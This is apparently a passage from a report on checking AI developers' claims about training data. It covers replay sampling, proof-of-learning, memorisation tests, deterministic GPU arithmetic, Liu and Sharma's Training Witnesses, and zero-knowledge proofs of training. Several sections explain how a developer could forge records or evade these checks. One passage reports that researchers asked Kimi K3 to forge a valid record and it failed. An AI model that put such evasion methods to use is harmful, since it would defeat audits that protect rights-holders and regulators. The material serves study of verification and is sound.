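Training is a calculation, so anyone with the same inputs and suitable chips can repeat part of it. In a replay check, the developer saves checkpoints throughout training and records which batches of data it used between checkpoints. It commits to this record with hashes before it learns which parts the verifier will examine. The verifier picks some stretches at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the recorded batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A clear difference means something in the record is false.

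Replaying samples of the run tests whether the developer trained the model on the data it declared, which a signature alone does not establish. A developer can sign a list of licensed text after training on something else, but to pass a replay check it also needs a series of checkpoints that training on the licensed text would produce.

Practical methods repeat only a sample of the training run. Repeating the whole run would be the most thorough check, but as Choi and colleagues point out, a government that did this for every model would spend as much on computing as all the developers together.

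### How many false steps a sample catches

Suppose the verifier replays each training step with probability *p*. One false step escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the choices are independent, *k* false steps all escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The table uses *p* = 1%. Its last column is based on the hypothetical run from the section on auditors, which had 610,000 steps of about 16.4 million tokens each. It counts 100,000 tokens as one book.

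| False steps | Chance of catching at least one | Undeclared books that would fill those steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 160 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1,600 |
| 100 | 63% | 16,000 |
| 459 | 99% | 75,000 |

A developer with 100 false steps would therefore escape detection about 37% of the time, and the chance of detection reaches 99% only when 459 steps are false. Those 459 steps are less than 0.08% of the run, so checking a small sample is very likely to expose large-scale falsification. A developer that falsified 1% of the steps would practically never escape detection.

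The formula depends on the number of false steps, not the amount of undeclared text, so it matters how the developer distributes the text. If 160 books fill a single step, the verifier will miss that step 99% of the time. If the developer spreads them over 4,000 steps, one passage per step, the verifier will almost certainly replay some of those steps. But only about one passage in 4,000 will differ in each, and the verifier may not notice so small a change.

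A verifier also has to start each replay from a saved checkpoint. If the developer saves one every 1,000 steps, the hypothetical run has 610 segments between checkpoints, and a 1% sample covers about six of them. A thousand false steps in a row could all fall in one segment, and the sample would then be no more likely to catch them than a single false step.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a procedure, mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. Someone who steals a finished model has its weights but not its training history. The owner can record that history by logging the weights at regular intervals, the examples used in each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The owner then encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes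 it with a date.

The verifier replays the stretches with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because genuine training moves in small steps and a forged history is likely to contain a few suspiciously big ones. It accepts a stretch if the replayed weights fall within a set distance of the recorded ones.

That tolerance is necessary because replays don't match exactly even when the developer is honest. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps. When they replayed single steps, the largest difference was about 0.1% of the distance between two models trained separately. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and data order, the difference grew to 96% of that distance. A verifier who re-ran everything and compared the final weights would therefore have learned almost nothing. Saving a checkpoint after each pass through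 the data kept the differences well below that level, and developers commonly save checkpoints that often anyway.

The starting weights need checking too, since a thief could fine-tune a stolen model for a few steps and claim that the stolen weights were randomly generated. Jia and colleagues test whether the starting weights have the statistical distribution that the developer's random-number program should produce. One of their models failed this test after an average of seven training steps and another after one step, when both were still barely better than guessing. A developer that starts from an existing model must also supply a record of that model's training, and so on back to a random start. If Huawei had kept these records for Pangu, they would have been much better evidence than a denial.

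But later researchers found ways to forge these records. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) attribute this weakness to differences between honest training runs, which force a verifier to accept results that are close but not identical. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* reports that fully fixing it depends on a better understanding of how training algorithms work.

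Jia and colleagues' original goal was also too modest for checking developers' claims. They wanted forging a record to cost at least as much as training the model, which would deter a thief trying to avoid that cost. But a developer that wants to hide that it trained on a pirate library has already paid for its training run, and it might be willing to pay as much again for a false record.

### Fixing the data order and testing for overfitting

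Choi and colleagues set the stricter goal that their proof-of-training-data should withstand any computationally feasible forgery. They don't claim to have proved that their methods achieve this, and they offer the methods as a first proposal for others to attack.

One of their defences fixes the order of the data. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a random number of its choice, and hashes the result. This gives a seed that determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer changes one letter in one document, the whole order changes, so the developer can't finish training and then look for a more acceptable dataset that fits the same checkpoints. It also can't easily write documents that push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches each document.

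The other main defence is the test based on brief overfitting to recent data. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, it calculates:

memorisation = average loss of *W* on unseen documents − loss of *W* on *d*

This score typically jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, then slowly declines. If the record places a group of documents between the sixth and seventh checkpoints but their scores don't jump at the seventh, the verifier has reason to replay that part of the run. Choi and colleagues found the pattern in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. It was clearer in larger models but appeared weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

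The test takes little compute because it needs no training. The verifier samples 1% of the data and makes four loss calculations for each sampled document or its comparison texts. Each calculation takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on a document, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3% of the original compute. With so little compute needed, the verifier can test every stretch. This matters if a developer has joined the records of two different runs, because the false join lies in a single stretch that a random sample would probably miss. In an experiment with such a record, the join was visible in the memorisation scores because the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised data supposedly used earlier.

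The memorisation test works only for data that the developer declared, since a verifier can't measure memorisation of a text it doesn't have. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one of the 18 stretches in a GPT-2 run, either 50% more web text or 5% more data consisting of computer code. The memorisation scores showed nothing unusual in either case, but replaying the stretch revealed both additions. The weights had also changed unusually much during that stretch, which a verifier could use to choose what to replay.

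They concede that the method would still miss modest additions to a few stretches of the training run, and that it can't yet detect copyright violations. A novelist couldn't use it to find out whether her book was in the data, though a regulator could use it to check whether a token count is roughly right.

### Why identical runs give different weights

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. If a program adds them in that order with 32-bit numbers and rounds the total to 16 bits, it gets 23.390625. Adding 0.2 before the longer number gives 23.375. The exact total lies almost halfway between these two 16-bit numbers, so a tiny error can change which way it rounds.

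A GPU splits each calculation among thousands of parallel threads and then combines their results. Different types of GPU split the work differently, and delays in fetching data from memory can further change the order in which the results are combined. Each difference is tiny, but every training step builds on the one before, so the two sets of weights diverge.

This noise can hide small lies. If the verifier must tolerate a certain difference between honest runs, it can't object to an undeclared passage whose effect is smaller than that. Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance by making the two runs match exactly:

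1. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Most differences affect only the last digits, which the rounding removes.
2. Sometimes the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so that one would round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded any value that might be close enough to a boundary for this to happen.
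3. The auditor follows the log wherever its own rounding would have gone the other way.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this method by training an image classifier with 23 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights in every pairing. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

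Once honest runs match exactly, the two sides can compare hashes instead of weights. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the half where the disagreement began, and keep halving until they find the first disputed step. For a run of 610,000 steps with a hash for each, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge can then re-run only that step to see who is wrong. This check also discourages auditors from raising false alarms.

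The method would be hard to use on a large model. The image classifier's log took up at least 91 megabytes per step, or about 7 terabytes over the run's roughly 78,000 steps. Nearly all of it was unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody can yet predict which values those will be. Leading developers also choose 16-bit or 8-bit numbers for their speed, and would lose much of that speed by calculating with more digits and rounding afterwards.

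The auditor in this scheme also repeats the entire run. That may be reasonable for a company that suspects a supplier of fine-tuning its model badly, but not for a regulator checking a run that cost millions of dollars. In principle, the auditor could use the same rounding log to replay only a random sample of the run, which would keep the cost low and still allow an exact comparison.

### How Training Witnesses records an update

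*Training Witnesses*, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, moves the replay to the developer's own machine. A program runs alongside training, repeats a random 1% of the updates moments after they happen and writes the results into the signed chain of records described in the previous section. The verifier does no training and needs only a single core of an ordinary processor to check the chain and the final model. Since the replay uses the same chips as the original update, differences between types of GPU don't arise.

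The program handles each update as follows:

1. Before the update, it records fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data and the optimiser state, which is a set of running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide the next change.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimiser state.
3. It hashes the record so far to produce a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, it replays the update.
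4. In a replay, it compares the fingerprint of the weights and the whole optimiser state with the recorded results. It also picks one weight at random and writes both versions of it into the record.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and links the record to the previous one.

The developer has to commit to the result of an update before anyone can know whether the program will replay it. It also can't keep training until a dishonest run passes. The recording program generates a new random number for each run, and the verifier allows only one attempt per number and counts an abandoned run as a failure. If each run contained 459 false steps, the developer would need about 100 complete runs on average before one went undetected.

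The record also includes a hash of the update program, which has a size limit. Without that limit, a developer could store undeclared text inside the program and truthfully report that the data files didn't contain it.

### Fingerprints of the weights and the data

Copying and storing all the weights at every step would be too slow, so the program stores a hash of a much shorter summary. For each row θ of a weight matrix, it calculates:

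*r* = θ*Q*

*Q* is a fixed table of numbers that reduces the *n* weights in the row to a summary, *r*, of *l* numbers. Its columns are at right angles to each other and came from random numbers, so any change to the row that leaves *r* exactly the same must alter at least *l* + 1 weights. If a row has 4,000 weights and the summary has 40 numbers, a developer can't alter 40 weights or fewer without changing the summary. To check whether the record belongs to the released model, the verifier can later apply the same table to that model and look for the result in the record.

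For the data, the program hashes each batch as a whole and also every run of *L* consecutive tokens, using a rolling hash:

*H* = (*d*₁*a*ᴸ⁻¹ + *d*₂*a*ᴸ⁻² + … + *d*ₗ) mod *m*

The *d*s are the numbers of the tokens, from the first to the last in the run, *a* is a fixed base and *m* is a large prime. "Mod *m*" means the remainder after dividing by *m*. In a toy example with runs of three tokens, a base of 10 and a prime of 97, tokens 5, 2 and 7 give 527, which leaves a remainder of 42. If the next token is 4, the program drops the 5 and adds the 4 to get 274, which leaves 80. Each new hash takes only a few operations, however long the run is.

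Anyone who has a text can hash its runs in the same way and search the record for them. In an inclusion query, they look for a match to confirm that the developer used the text. In an exclusion query, they check that nothing matches, for example to show that a benchmark's questions were not in the training data. Searching the record is a far stronger test of absence than looking for traces in the finished weights, because the record, unlike those traces, doesn't fade during training.

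But like the signed records described earlier, both queries miss reworded texts, and they don't show where the developer got a text or whether it paid for it.

### What open-weight developers can certify

The verifier needs the finished weights to connect the record to a model, and it needs texts to look up in the record. So the system can't certify anything about a model available only as an online service, and if a developer releases its weights but not its data, the system can certify only that a text was absent. This check should work for any text the verifier has, not just benchmark questions, so a publisher could search for its own books. But the verifier can't turn hashes of unknown text back into a list of sources, so it can't confirm a claim such as "we trained only on licensed text".

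Liu and Sharma also run a public website that checks developers' records. It compares the hashes with a collection of known datasets and shows how much of the training text matched. Some developers may dislike this, since it lets outsiders test guesses about data the developers have not published.

The record begins with the starting weights and doesn't cover how they were produced. For a model supposedly trained from scratch, the verifier must check that these weights are random, for instance with the statistical test Jia and colleagues use. For a fine-tuned model, the record omits everything before the fine-tuning.

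### How strong the guarantee is

Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes and that a run with *k* false updates passes with probability at most εᵏ, where ε is the highest chance that a single false update goes undetected. The value of ε depends on the kind of cheating.

Training on undeclared text normally changes the optimiser state. The replay compares the full state, so a false update goes undetected only if the program doesn't replay it. ε is therefore 0.99, and the ordinary sampling formula applies.

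The guarantee is far weaker if a developer alters the weights directly in a way designed to leave both the optimiser state and the summary unchanged. It then depends only on the one weight chosen at random in each replay. In a model with 2 billion weights and a shortest summary of 40 numbers, such an alteration might affect just 41 weights. The guaranteed chance of catching it in one update is 1% × 41 ÷ 2 billion, or about 2 in 10 billion. Even if all 610,000 updates in a run were false in this way, the guaranteed chance of catching any of them would be only about 1 in 8,000.

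That is the mathematically guaranteed minimum, and actual detection could be much better. An alteration confined to 41 weights per update may not achieve anything useful. Liu and Sharma tested this by training a model with 100 million parameters to change its answers on one set of short texts, keep its answers on another and avoid changing the summary. In their results, the summary still revealed every altered version, partly because the arithmetic had limited precision. The harder they tried to keep the summary the same, the less they could change the targeted answers without damaging the others. These results are encouraging, but they cover one small model and only the attacks that Liu and Sharma thought of.

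### The experiments on cost and detection

Liu and Sharma trained language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and the system replayed 1% of the updates. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two Nvidia H100 chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system didn't change the result of training. In a short run on the same hardware, the loss was identical with and without it.

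To test detection, they replaced, added or removed passages throughout a run. They caught nearly all the dishonest runs once the amount of altered text reached the levels other researchers have used to plant harmful behaviour in a model. The detection rates closely matched those predicted by the sampling formula. Choi and colleagues' method did poorly on added text, as expected from its design.

The false passages in these tests were spread evenly, which makes them easier to catch by random sampling. If a developer put all its undeclared text into a few updates, the odds in the table above would apply, and replaying 1% of the updates would usually miss the text. Replaying 10% would give a 99% chance of catching at least one false update if there were only 44 of them, but it would make training slower.

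### The program that the developer must not be able to forge

In the other replay checks, the verifier or an auditor repeats the calculation. Here, a program on the developer's computer repeats it, and the verifier trusts the result because the program signed it. If the developer could extract the signing keys or alter the program undetected, it could forge a flawless record of a run that never took place.

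Liu and Sharma protect the program with white-box cryptography, which scrambles software so that its secret keys are hard to find even for someone who can watch it run. They assume that the developer can't imitate, extract or modify the scrambled part. This assumption is much stronger than those behind hashes and signatures, because the developer owns the machine and can study the program for as long as it likes. Part of the system also has to share a running Python process with the developer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their defences there "best-effort".

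They gave a packaged copy of the system to Kimi K3, Moonshot's model, and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It failed after eight hours. They describe this as a minimal exercise, not a professional security audit. One failed attempt by one model is weak evidence that a company with skilled engineers, several stronger models and a few months would fail too.

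The assumption may be good enough for academic research. Liu and Sharma designed the system largely for machine learning papers, whose authors would risk their reputations by breaking it and usually have little to gain. A developer facing a billion-dollar copyright claim has a much stronger motive to break it, so the signing program would need better protection, such as a trusted execution environment or the zero-knowledge methods that Liu and Sharma propose as a slower alternative.

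### From small experiments to frontier runs

For the largest models, the main obstacles to replaying a sample are hardware and storage rather than the cost of computing. Replaying 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, or $53,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price. But the verifier would also need a cluster that can hold the model and split the work in a similar way to the original run. A checkpoint with a 32-bit weight and two 32-bit optimiser values for each of V3's 671 billion parameters takes up about 8 terabytes, so a hundred checkpoints would take up about 800 terabytes.

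Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the hardware that a verifier needs. The verifier picks a stretch of the training run and asks the developer to re-run it on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier then picks one of the shorter stretches between the new checkpoints and asks again, until the stretch is small enough to check on the verifier's own machines.

None of the experiments comes close to the scale of a run on thousands of chips, let alone one spread over several data centres. Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training to future work. In a large cluster, network delays can change the order in which results from different chips arrive, and engineers replace broken chips during a run. So a replay on different machines would need either a larger tolerance for differences or an extremely detailed log. The developer would also have to combine the records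 from every data centre.

A complete record of one run doesn't show that there were no others, though compute accounting could help rule them out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also points out that if a verifier can account for nearly all of a developer's chips, the developer has little computing power left to forge a training history.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples as it goes, so the developer can't fix their order in advance. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning for that reason. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that checks on how the examples were generated might make up for this. It also describes re-running a random sample of a model's answers, and says the random variation between chips is easy to control when a model is only answering prompts.

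A verifier might therefore replay each step in order, from generating an answer to grading it and updating the model. This was not tried in any of the experiments described here. Like an attestation, such a replay would not detect a faulty grader.

The verifier also needs to check the developer's code. A supposed training program might load finished weights hidden in the data files instead of calculating them, and a replay would then match perfectly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that developers divide their code into standard parts, with a short rule for changing the weights. The verifier could then replace the part that calculates the changes with its own version and see whether the result stays the same. Developers would have to rewrite some code, and they may also have to supply a second version to show how fast the original ran.

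To replay part of the run, an outsider also needs access to the training data, weights and code, which are the things developers most want to protect. Choi and colleagues suggest using a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world, much like the sealed computers in Cankaya's plan for network taps. For a frontier model, that cluster would need a great many machines.

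## Zero-knowledge proofs about training

A zero-knowledge proof would let an outsider check a developer's statement about training without seeing the data, weights or code. The developer produces a file that proves the statement and reveals nothing else about them. The main obstacle is the computation this takes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested several systems and found that proving an AI calculation took between about 90 and 11,000 times as long as doing it.

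### What a proof guarantees

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties that a zero-knowledge proof about training needs. A game with two balls illustrates the main ones. Ben can't tell red from green, and Anna wants to convince him that two balls differ in colour. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. They play 20 rounds.

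- Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. If the balls differ in colour, Anna is right every time.
- Soundness means that a false statement almost never passes. If the balls have the same colour, Anna has to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times is about one in a million.
- Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Ben never finds out which ball is red. Anna's answers tell him only whether he swapped the balls, which he already knew.

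In a proof about training, the developer plays Anna's part and the auditor plays Ben's. The auditor doesn't have to be present, because a hash of the developer's earlier messages can replace the auditor's random choices. Checking the proof has to be much faster than repeating the training.

### Turning a training step into equations

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and multiplies it by an input, *x*, to make a prediction. The weight starts at 3, and the training example has an input of 2 and a target, *t*, of 4. With a learning rate of one quarter, the training step consists of four equations:

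| Calculation | Equation | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | *p* = *wx* | 6 = 3 × 2 |
| Error | *e* = *p* − *t* | 2 = 6 − 4 |
| Gradient | *g* = *ex* | 4 = 2 × 2 |
| New weight | 4*w*′ = 4*w* − *g* | 8 = 12 − 4 |

The new weight, *w*′, is therefore 2. The developer commits to all these numbers and proves, without revealing them, that they satisfy the equations. If the developer used a different example or changed the weight afterwards, at least one equation would normally fail.

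Real models need two conversions before a proof system can handle them. Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer multiplies each weight by a fixed scale and rounds the result. Functions such as exponentials don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications, so the system lists their permitted input-output pairs in a public table, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table.

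Multiplying matrices produces enormous sums, which a verifier can check without adding them up by using a method called sumcheck. Say the developer claims that four hidden numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, add up to 17. It finds a formula that gives these numbers when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = 3 − *a* + 2*b* + 3*ab*

1. The developer adds *f*(*a*, 0) and *f*(*a*, 1) and sends the result, 8 + *a*. The verifier checks that its values at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, which are 8 and 9, add up to 17.
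2. The verifier picks a random value for *a*, say 4. The formula 8 + *a* then gives 12.
3. The developer sends *f*(4, *b*), which is −1 + 14*b*. The verifier checks that its values at *b* = 0 and *b* = 1, which are −1 and 13, add up to 12.
4. The verifier picks a random value for *b*, say 3, which gives 41. The developer uses its commitment to prove that *f*(4, 3) really is 41.

A developer that claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula's line would almost certainly be wrong at the verifier's random value, and the error would carry over into the next round. Liang and colleagues' system draws these values from about 2²⁵⁵ possibilities. A sum of a billion numbers needs only 30 rounds. In a full zero-knowledge version, the developer also masks the formulas with random numbers so that they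 reveal nothing about the data.

### Training history and test results

Researchers use the phrase "proof of training" for two very different claims: that a model's weights came from running a specific procedure on specific data, and that the weights achieve a specific score on the auditor's questions. The second claim describes a test result rather than the model's training history.

A zero-knowledge proof verifies a claim about how a developer trained a model only if it proves the training history. Suppose a developer says it trained a model from scratch on licensed text, but it actually copied a rival's weights or used a pirate library. It could still produce a valid proof that the model scores highly, but not a valid proof of the claimed history, as long as that second proof has to start from random weights and cover every step.

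A complete zero-knowledge proof would cover every training step, so it would rule out undeclared text even in the steps that a replay check skips when it samples. But like an attestation, it would show only that training used the committed dataset, not where the developer got the text in it.

### From logistic regression to language models

In 2023 Garg, Goel and colleagues published the first practical proofs of a training history. They worked with logistic regression, a simple method that predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of the inputs. Policharla, a member of the team, puts the overhead at about 4,000 times for a 4-gigabyte dataset in a summary of the work (*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, 2024). A developer could also prove statistical facts about the dataset without revealing it.

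*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extends proofs of training to neural networks with a system called Kaizen. After each training step, the developer proves both that the step was correct and that the previous proof was valid. The latest proof therefore covers all the training so far, and the time needed to check it doesn't grow with the number of steps.

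Kaizen's developers tested it on VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters. Their preprint gives a proving time of 22 minutes per training step, and Liang and colleagues cite a later figure of 882 seconds (about 15 minutes). At the faster speed, proving a million steps one after another would take about 28 years.

*zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for an eight-layer network that also has 10 million parameters. The two times aren't directly comparable, because VGG-11 applies each weight at many points in an image and so does much more arithmetic per parameter.

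Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) were the first to prove fine-tuning steps for large language models, in *zkLoRA*. Their system, since renamed VeriLoRA, handles a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices that correct them. A matrix with 5,120 rows and columns has about 26 million weights, but a typical correction to it might have only 82,000.

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
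|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments | 30 seconds |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10 million | 15 minutes per step, plus 4 for commitments | 0.13 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B | 13 billion, nearly all frozen | About 250 seconds per step, plus 554 for commitments | 4 seconds |

VeriLoRA's times are for training steps that use one example each, whereas developers usually use many examples per step. At 250 seconds per example, one chip would need about 71 years to prove a single pass through the 9.01 million samples in the Rufus-Air recipe. A thousand chips could do it in about 26 days if they proved different steps at the same time. A large company might be able to afford that, but the proof would cover only a light form of fine-tuning on a fairly small model.

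A VeriLoRA proof could support a developer's claim about which model it started from. If that model's weights are public, anyone can confirm the claim. The proof gives no evidence about how the starting model was trained.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes folding the proofs for all the steps into one certificate, along with commitments to the data's sources and licences. It reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so the speed is hard to interpret. Like other signed records, the certificate can't show whether those licences were valid.

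### Proving that weights fit the data

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a developer to prove that a model's weights are close to the best possible weights for a committed dataset, without proving how the developer found them.

In the one-weight example, the new weight of 2 predicts the target exactly, so it is the best weight for that example. A verifier could confirm this without knowing that the weight started at 3. The size of the statement to prove therefore doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

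A proof that the weights are close to the optimum also limits how much a developer can gain by choosing among random seeds, which a proof of the training history does not. A developer could run the declared procedure honestly with thousands of seeds, then publish whichever model favoured the group it preferred. A proof of that model's training history would be valid, because the run was correct.

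The method applies to convex problems, in which the error forms a single bowl with a lowest point. The proof is also fairly good evidence about the data, because adding undeclared examples usually moves the lowest point, though the proof may still pass if the point moves only slightly. The method doesn't apply to language models, because their training isn't convex. Their error has many valleys, and nobody can calculate the best possible weights for comparison.

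### Commit, challenge, prove

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, published in October 2026, has "proof of training" in its name but proves a test result. It works in five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a way of scoring the model and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer fixes the model's design and commits to its weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them, commits to the intermediate results and states the score.
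5. Starting from the last layer and working back to the first, the developer proves that the committed weights produce that score.

The order prevents the developer from tuning the weights to the test, because it has to commit to them before it sees the questions. The statement it proves is:

*v* = *L*(*f*(*S*))

Here *f* is the committed model, *S* the auditor's texts, *L* the scoring rule and *v* the score. The formula doesn't include the training data, the number of training steps or the method of adjusting the weights. Liang and colleagues warn that the certificate does not guarantee the model's provenance.

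Reported proving times for texts of 512 tokens are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes under half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but a developer needs to do this only once per model.

Liang and colleagues estimated these figures by adding up separate timings of the main operations on synthetic numbers, rather than by timing complete proofs of real models. They estimated some of the operations' times from measurements at other sizes. The timings cover matrix multiplication, attention, normalisation, activation functions and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Softmax accounts for 56–64% of the total for the smaller models.

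The reported comparison between zkLLMPoT and Kaizen also needs care. zkLLMPoT is much faster, even on a much larger model, mainly because it proves one run of the finished model, while Kaizen proves the calculations that changed the weights.

A proof of a test result can still help someone investigate training. Membership inference needs a model's loss on a text, which many commercial services don't reveal. With zkLLMPoT, a developer could prove the loss on a novelist's chapter without releasing its weights. The novelist could then be confident that the loss was right for the committed model, but membership inference would still have high error rates.

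### A plan for frontier pre-training

None of these systems is close to handling frontier pre-training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reported an overhead of about 500,000 times for zero-knowledge proofs of training. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, so at that overhead a proof would cost about $2.8 trillion.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that this cost comes from the design of current systems and not from zero-knowledge proofs as such. In June 2026 they estimated that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away and would make training only 2–10% more expensive. Their plan combines a specification fixed in advance, observation of the network and proofs of random samples:

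1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the training step. The specification covers everything from the model's layers to the order in which the chips add numbers. It stays private, and the auditor receives only its hash.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
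3. During training, the developer commits to six intermediate results per layer at every step. Network taps or attested network cards record hashes of the data passing between machines.
4. The auditor freezes the record and only then reveals which steps and values it will check. The developer re-runs the relevant calculations and proves that they match its own commitments and, where the data crossed the network, the independent hashes.

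Without the network evidence, a developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place. The plan therefore relies on physical security or trusted network hardware as well as mathematics.

The proofs check the 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that the chips actually performed, including the rounding. Earlier systems convert the model to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different calculation. Each proof can also carry a running total of compute:

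compute so far = previous total + compute in this step

If the developer commits to a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, the proof also has to show that the total is still below it.

### Why the new estimate is so much lower

Most of the reduction in work comes from checking only a sample of the results. One large matrix multiplication in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces about 34 million numbers, and the plan is to recalculate 4,605 of them. If 1% of the results were wrong, the chance of missing every error would be only about 10⁻²⁰, according to the sampling formula for replay checks, but a single wrong number would almost certainly go undetected. Peigné and colleagues estimate that sampling reduces a full training step from 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations to 2.6 × 10¹³. The estimates are rough, since these figures imply a reduction by a factor of about 210,000, while the paper also gives it as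 82,000.

Even after this saving, proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a $100 million training run this way would cost $1.4 billion. Peigné and colleagues instead suggest full proofs for 10 steps and more than 10,000 smaller checks, for about $326,000. The 500,000-fold estimate is for systems that prove the whole calculation, while the 2–10% estimate is for a weaker guarantee that leaves almost all of it unproved.

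Sampling may be enough to catch large amounts of undeclared data. If the developer trains on α times the declared amount and the auditor checks the inputs of *Q* random steps, then:

chance of detection = 1 − α⁻*ᵠ*

An auditor who makes seven checks has a 99% chance of catching a developer that used twice as much data as it declared. If the developer added only 1%, the auditor would need 463 checks for the same chance. As with replay checks, these odds assume that the extra text fills whole steps.

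### Measured and projected figures

Peigné and colleagues have measured only part of their 2–10% estimate:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.6–8.2% slower training so that every result is exactly repeatable | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100 chips |
| 0.5–1.5% for hashing intermediate results | Projected from a slower prototype |
| About 90 equations for each multiplication and addition | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
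| A million equations proved per second on each chip | Assumed, and possibly optimistic |
| $326,000 for the sampled proofs | Calculated from the two previous figures |
| 36 months | Forecast that depends on progress in several fields |

The measured overhead rose with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. These measurements cover only one way of dividing a model among chips. Large runs often add tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix calculations among the chips in a machine. In separate tests of the communication required for tensor parallelism, the repeatable settings reduced bandwidth by 64–89%. Peigné and colleagues expect custom software, which they haven't built, to recover most of that loss.

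Xia and colleagues cite a similar system for fine-tuning that saves commitments during training and later re-runs samples in trusted hardware. It slowed training by 11–36%. The designs differ, but this suggests that the 2–10% estimate may be optimistic.

The largest uncertainty is whether the central proof will work. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, for a full language model in the number formats that chips normally use. Peigné and colleagues set a first target of a model with one million parameters, and say that failure would force them to redesign the system. The title of their paper is therefore a prediction supported by cost estimates.

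### What the plan leaves out

The design covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, whose choice of experts depends on the text
- reinforcement learning
- training across several data centres, where different organisations may control parts of the network
- traffic between chips inside the same machine, which the network taps can't observe.

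Peigné and colleagues believe they can add all of these without replacing the basic design. For reinforcement learning, they would start with tasks that a fixed rule can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers. If a trained model did the grading, its own training would need a proof too.

Their list of 13 open problems also includes hardware faults. They expect a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's to have between about 100 and 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong result without reporting a problem. As with network taps, an honest developer could therefore fail a check, and a dishonest one could try to pass off its changes as hardware faults.

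### Proof costs in late 2026

The November 2026 survey by Xia and colleagues shows that ordinary proofs of training are still slow. With VeriLoRA, proving a fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model took 5,000 times as long as the step itself for a 64-token text, and 11,100 times as long for a 2,048-token text. For a 13-billion-parameter model and the longer text, proving took 327 seconds and checking took 47, far more than the 4 seconds or less that the developers had reported. These slower results did not come from a competing group, since Wang helped develop VeriLoRA.

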